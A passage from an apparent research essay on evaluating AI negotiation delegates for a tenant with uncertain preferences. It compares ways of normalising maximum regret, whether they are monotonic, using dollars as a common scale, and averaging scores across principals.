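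Dividing by average regret compares the delegate with someone who picks a lease from the list at random. A score of 2 means that, for some consistent tenant, the delegate's regret was twice the random picker's average. Dividing by the full span gives the same result as rescoring each issue from 0 to 1 over the listed deals and then calculating maximum regret.

The gap is the most familiar of the four, since Microsoft's Outcome Optimality is one minus regret divided by the gap. It works well there because the tester knows the utility function. With many possible utility functions, it can fail badly:

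| Lease | Maximum regret | Divided by average regret | Divided by the gap | Divided by distance to the imaginary worst | Divided by the full span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal 1 | 30 | 2.00 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Deal 2 | 15 | 4.00 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Deal 3 | 40 | 4.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deal 4 | 10 | 1.71 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

When the judge divides by the gap, all four leases get 1, the worst possible score, because each is last or tied for last for some tenant. Deal 3 is the worst lease for a tenant who cares only about rent, and Deal 2 for one who cares equally about rent and flexibility. At weights of (0.7, 0.3, 0), Deal 1 is worth 60 and every other lease is worth more. At (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), Deals 2, 3 and 4 tie for last at 57.5, behind Deal 1 at 60. That loss of 2.5 points is the whole gap for that tenant, so it counts as much as Deal 3's loss of 40.

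Dividing by the average regret has a similar weakness. At weights of about (0.52, 0.30, 0.19), Deals 1, 3 and 4 are each worth 60 and Deal 2 is worth 58.1. Only Deal 2 has any regret, so the average across the four deals is a quarter of Deal 2's regret, and Deal 2 scores 4 for a loss of less than two points.

### Why the corners are no longer enough

The weights (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) aren't corners of the tenant's triangle. A judge who divided by the gap but checked only the corners would score Deals 1 and 4 at 0.75 each. The gap can shrink faster than the regret on the way from one corner to another, so the ratio of regret to gap can be highest in between.

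A linear programme can search the whole triangle. Since only the proportions of the weights matter, the judge can stretch or shrink each set of weights until its gap is exactly 1. The ratio is then just the regret. For each rival y, the judge maximises u(y) − u(x), subject to:

- w(rent) ≥ w(flexibility) ≥ w(date) ≥ 0
- low ≤ u(z) ≤ high, for every deal z on the list
- high − low ≤ 1

The solver also chooses two extra variables, *low* and *high*. The last constraint needs only "≤", because if the gap were below 1, the solver could get a larger answer by enlarging all the weights. The score is the largest answer over all the rivals. For Deal 1 against Deal 4, the answer is 1. One solution that gives it is 7/110 for rent, 3/110 for flexibility and zero for the date, which are the weights 0.7, 0.3 and 0 divided by 11.

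This still takes one linear programme per rival, as ordinary maximum regret does, but each programme has about two more constraints per listed deal. The corner check is still valid for the distance to the imaginary worst and for the full span.

### Does a score improve when it should?

Wilson tests the four scores against three requirements, which he calls monotonicity properties. Each describes a change that seems to favour the signed deal, so it shouldn't raise the deal's ratio of regret to D under given weights.

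- *Type I*: the signed deal improves on some issue, and nothing else changes.
- *Type II*: other deals get worse, but the utility of the best deal stays the same.
- *Type III*: the best deal gets worse but remains the best, and nothing else changes.

| Regret divided by | Type I | Type II | Type III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average regret | Yes | Yes | Only if the signed deal is at least as good as the average |
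| Gap | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distance to the imaginary worst | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full span | Yes | No | No |

The full span fails type II. Suppose Deal 3's flexibility score drops from 90 to 60. Deal 2's score then rises from 0.27 to 0.33. The new score comes from a tenant who weighs the three issues equally, and neither Deal 2 nor her best lease has changed in value. But the range of flexibility on the list has shrunk, so the same loss counts for more. A delegate that signed Deal 2 would get a worse score because Deal 3 got worse.

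Average regret can fail type III because the ratios of the deals' regrets to that average must themselves average 1, so they can't all fall. For a tenant who cares only about rent, the four regrets are 30, 0, 40 and 10, with an average of 20. If Deal 2's rent score drops from 90 to 85, Deal 3's regret falls from 40 to 35, but the average falls to 16.25, so Deal 3's ratio rises from 2 to about 2.15.

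Duplicates cause more trouble for the average. The post *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* compares five ways of putting utility functions on a common scale, and listing an option twice changes all of them except the one based on the maximum and minimum. If the landlord has two identical flats on Deal 2's terms, the average regret of the tenant who cares only about rent falls from 20 to 16, and Deal 1's ratio for her rises from 1.5 to 1.9.

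The distance to the imaginary worst looks the most useful of the four for a judge. It meets all three requirements and still separates the leases. But unlike plain maximum regret, it can be lowered by adding a lease that no tenant wants. Adding one that scores 0 on every issue changes no regret, yet Deal 1's score falls from 0.75 to 0.33. Dividing by the gap is affected even more, since the four scores fall from 1 to between 0.17 and 0.44. A developer could improve its delegate's score by persuading the tester to list some terrible leases.

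### Using money as the common scale

If one of the issues is money, a judge can convert each possible tenant's loss into dollars, as in the example of leases A and B. Each point of rent is worth $5 a month here, so:

regret in dollars = $5 × regret in points / w(rent)

This settles the example of the firm. In money, A's maximum regret is €5 a unit and B's is €1, whether the analyst works in euros or cents. For the tenant, the results are less comforting:

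| Lease | Maximum regret in points | Maximum regret in dollars a month |
|---|---|---|
| Deal 1 | 30 | $150 |
| Deal 2 | 15 | $200 |
| Deal 3 | 40 | $200 |
| Deal 4 | 10 | $150 |

Measured in dollars, Deal 1 ties with Deal 4 as a minimax deal, and the 20-point excess that made the delegate look careless becomes zero. The witness against Deal 4 is a tenant who weighs the three issues equally. She loses only 10 points by getting Deal 4 instead of Deal 1, but each dollar matters less to her than to someone who cares only about rent, so making up for them would take a rent cut of $150 a month.

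Wilson considers a limit on the weights that happens to agree with the dollar figures here. The judge requires each weight to be at most 1, instead of requiring the weights to add up to 1. Rent always has the largest weight, so this fixes the value of a dollar in the worst case, and the four maximum regrets become 30, 40, 40 and 30 points. In general, the maximum regret under this limit is at least the usual maximum regret, and at most the usual one multiplied by the number of issues.

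Dollars seem the better scale for the tenant in this example. All her possible selves have the same income and the same rent to pay, and she can check "you may have lost the equivalent of $150 a month" against her own judgement. The assumption that they all care equally about the difference between an ideal lease and a terrible one is harder to explain to her and to defend. So the delegate has a stronger defence than its score of 30 suggests, though the delegate still can't claim to have done better than Deal 4.

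Money works as a common scale here because the tenant's remarks guarantee that rent has at least a third of the weight. If she had ranked rent last, its weight could be zero, and then no sum would compensate her for a loss of flexibility. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about combining moral theories, proposes making a dollar worth the same under every theory, but notes that this can give pathological results when a theory places no value on dollars. The commenter suggests using a broad basket of resources instead, such as a small share of everything a person owns. A judge could similarly measure losses against a package the tenant is sure to value, such as $50 off the rent plus a tie-in one month shorter.

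The conversion also assumes that every dollar is worth the same to a given tenant. Someone who can barely afford $1,300 may care far more about the next $100 than the formula implies. In a negotiation that doesn't involve money, such as one over a meeting time, the judge needs another common unit or must report results on several scales.

### Comparing scores between principals

Testers will usually want to average scores over many principals. Suppose a delegate scores 30 points for the tenant and 10 for a company buying software. The average of 20 means very little because the points come from different ranges, $500 of monthly rent for the tenant and perhaps $5 million for the company.

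Dollars give the two losses a common unit, but the company's losses would far outweigh the tenant's. Dollar amounts also don't reflect that $150 a month may be a serious loss to one tenant and trivial to another. This might be acceptable to a tester measuring total money lost, but generally not to one measuring how well delegates serve people.

A tester can instead divide each principal's regret by her own range of utilities, so that everyone counts equally. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* distinguishes three ways this step can be read: as a claim that everyone's best outcomes are equally good and worst outcomes equally bad, as a fairness rule that stops people with very strong preferences from dominating, or as just a way to reach a result when no true comparison exists. A tester can defend the fairness rule without believing the factual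 claim, but should state which interpretation the average relies on.

The article also argues against setting the range separately for each decision, because that hides differences in what is at stake. A tenant choosing among four nearly identical leases would then count as much as one who might end up homeless. Separate ranges can also produce cycles when decisions are made by averaging the rescaled utilities, as direct comparisons between leases can. The article prefers one scale for all the decisions someone might face, and equalising variance rather than range, though it acknowledges that such a scale is much harder to apply. A tester could approximate it by giving each simulated tenant many landlords and setting her range across all their leases.

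*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) keeps some of the information about stakes by dividing the average regret over many situations by the average range, instead of dividing in each situation and then averaging. Suppose a delegate loses 2.5 points out of a possible 2.5 in one negotiation and 10 out of a possible 40 in another. The average of the two ratios is 0.63, but the ratio of the averages is 12.5/42.5, or 0.29, because the low-stakes failure gets little weight. The formula suits one tenant dealing with several landlords, because the tenant's losses are already in the same units. For different principals, the tester would first have to put their utilities on a common scale.

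If the only aim is to find out which of two delegates is better, the tester can avoid comparing one person's losses with another's. Both delegates bargain for the same principals with the same counterparts, and the tester counts how often each gets the lower maximum regret, so each comparison is between two deals for the same person. The count ignores how large the differences are. It also still depends on the scale used for each principal, since Deal 4 has a lower maximum regret than Deal 1 in points but the same maximum regret in dollars.
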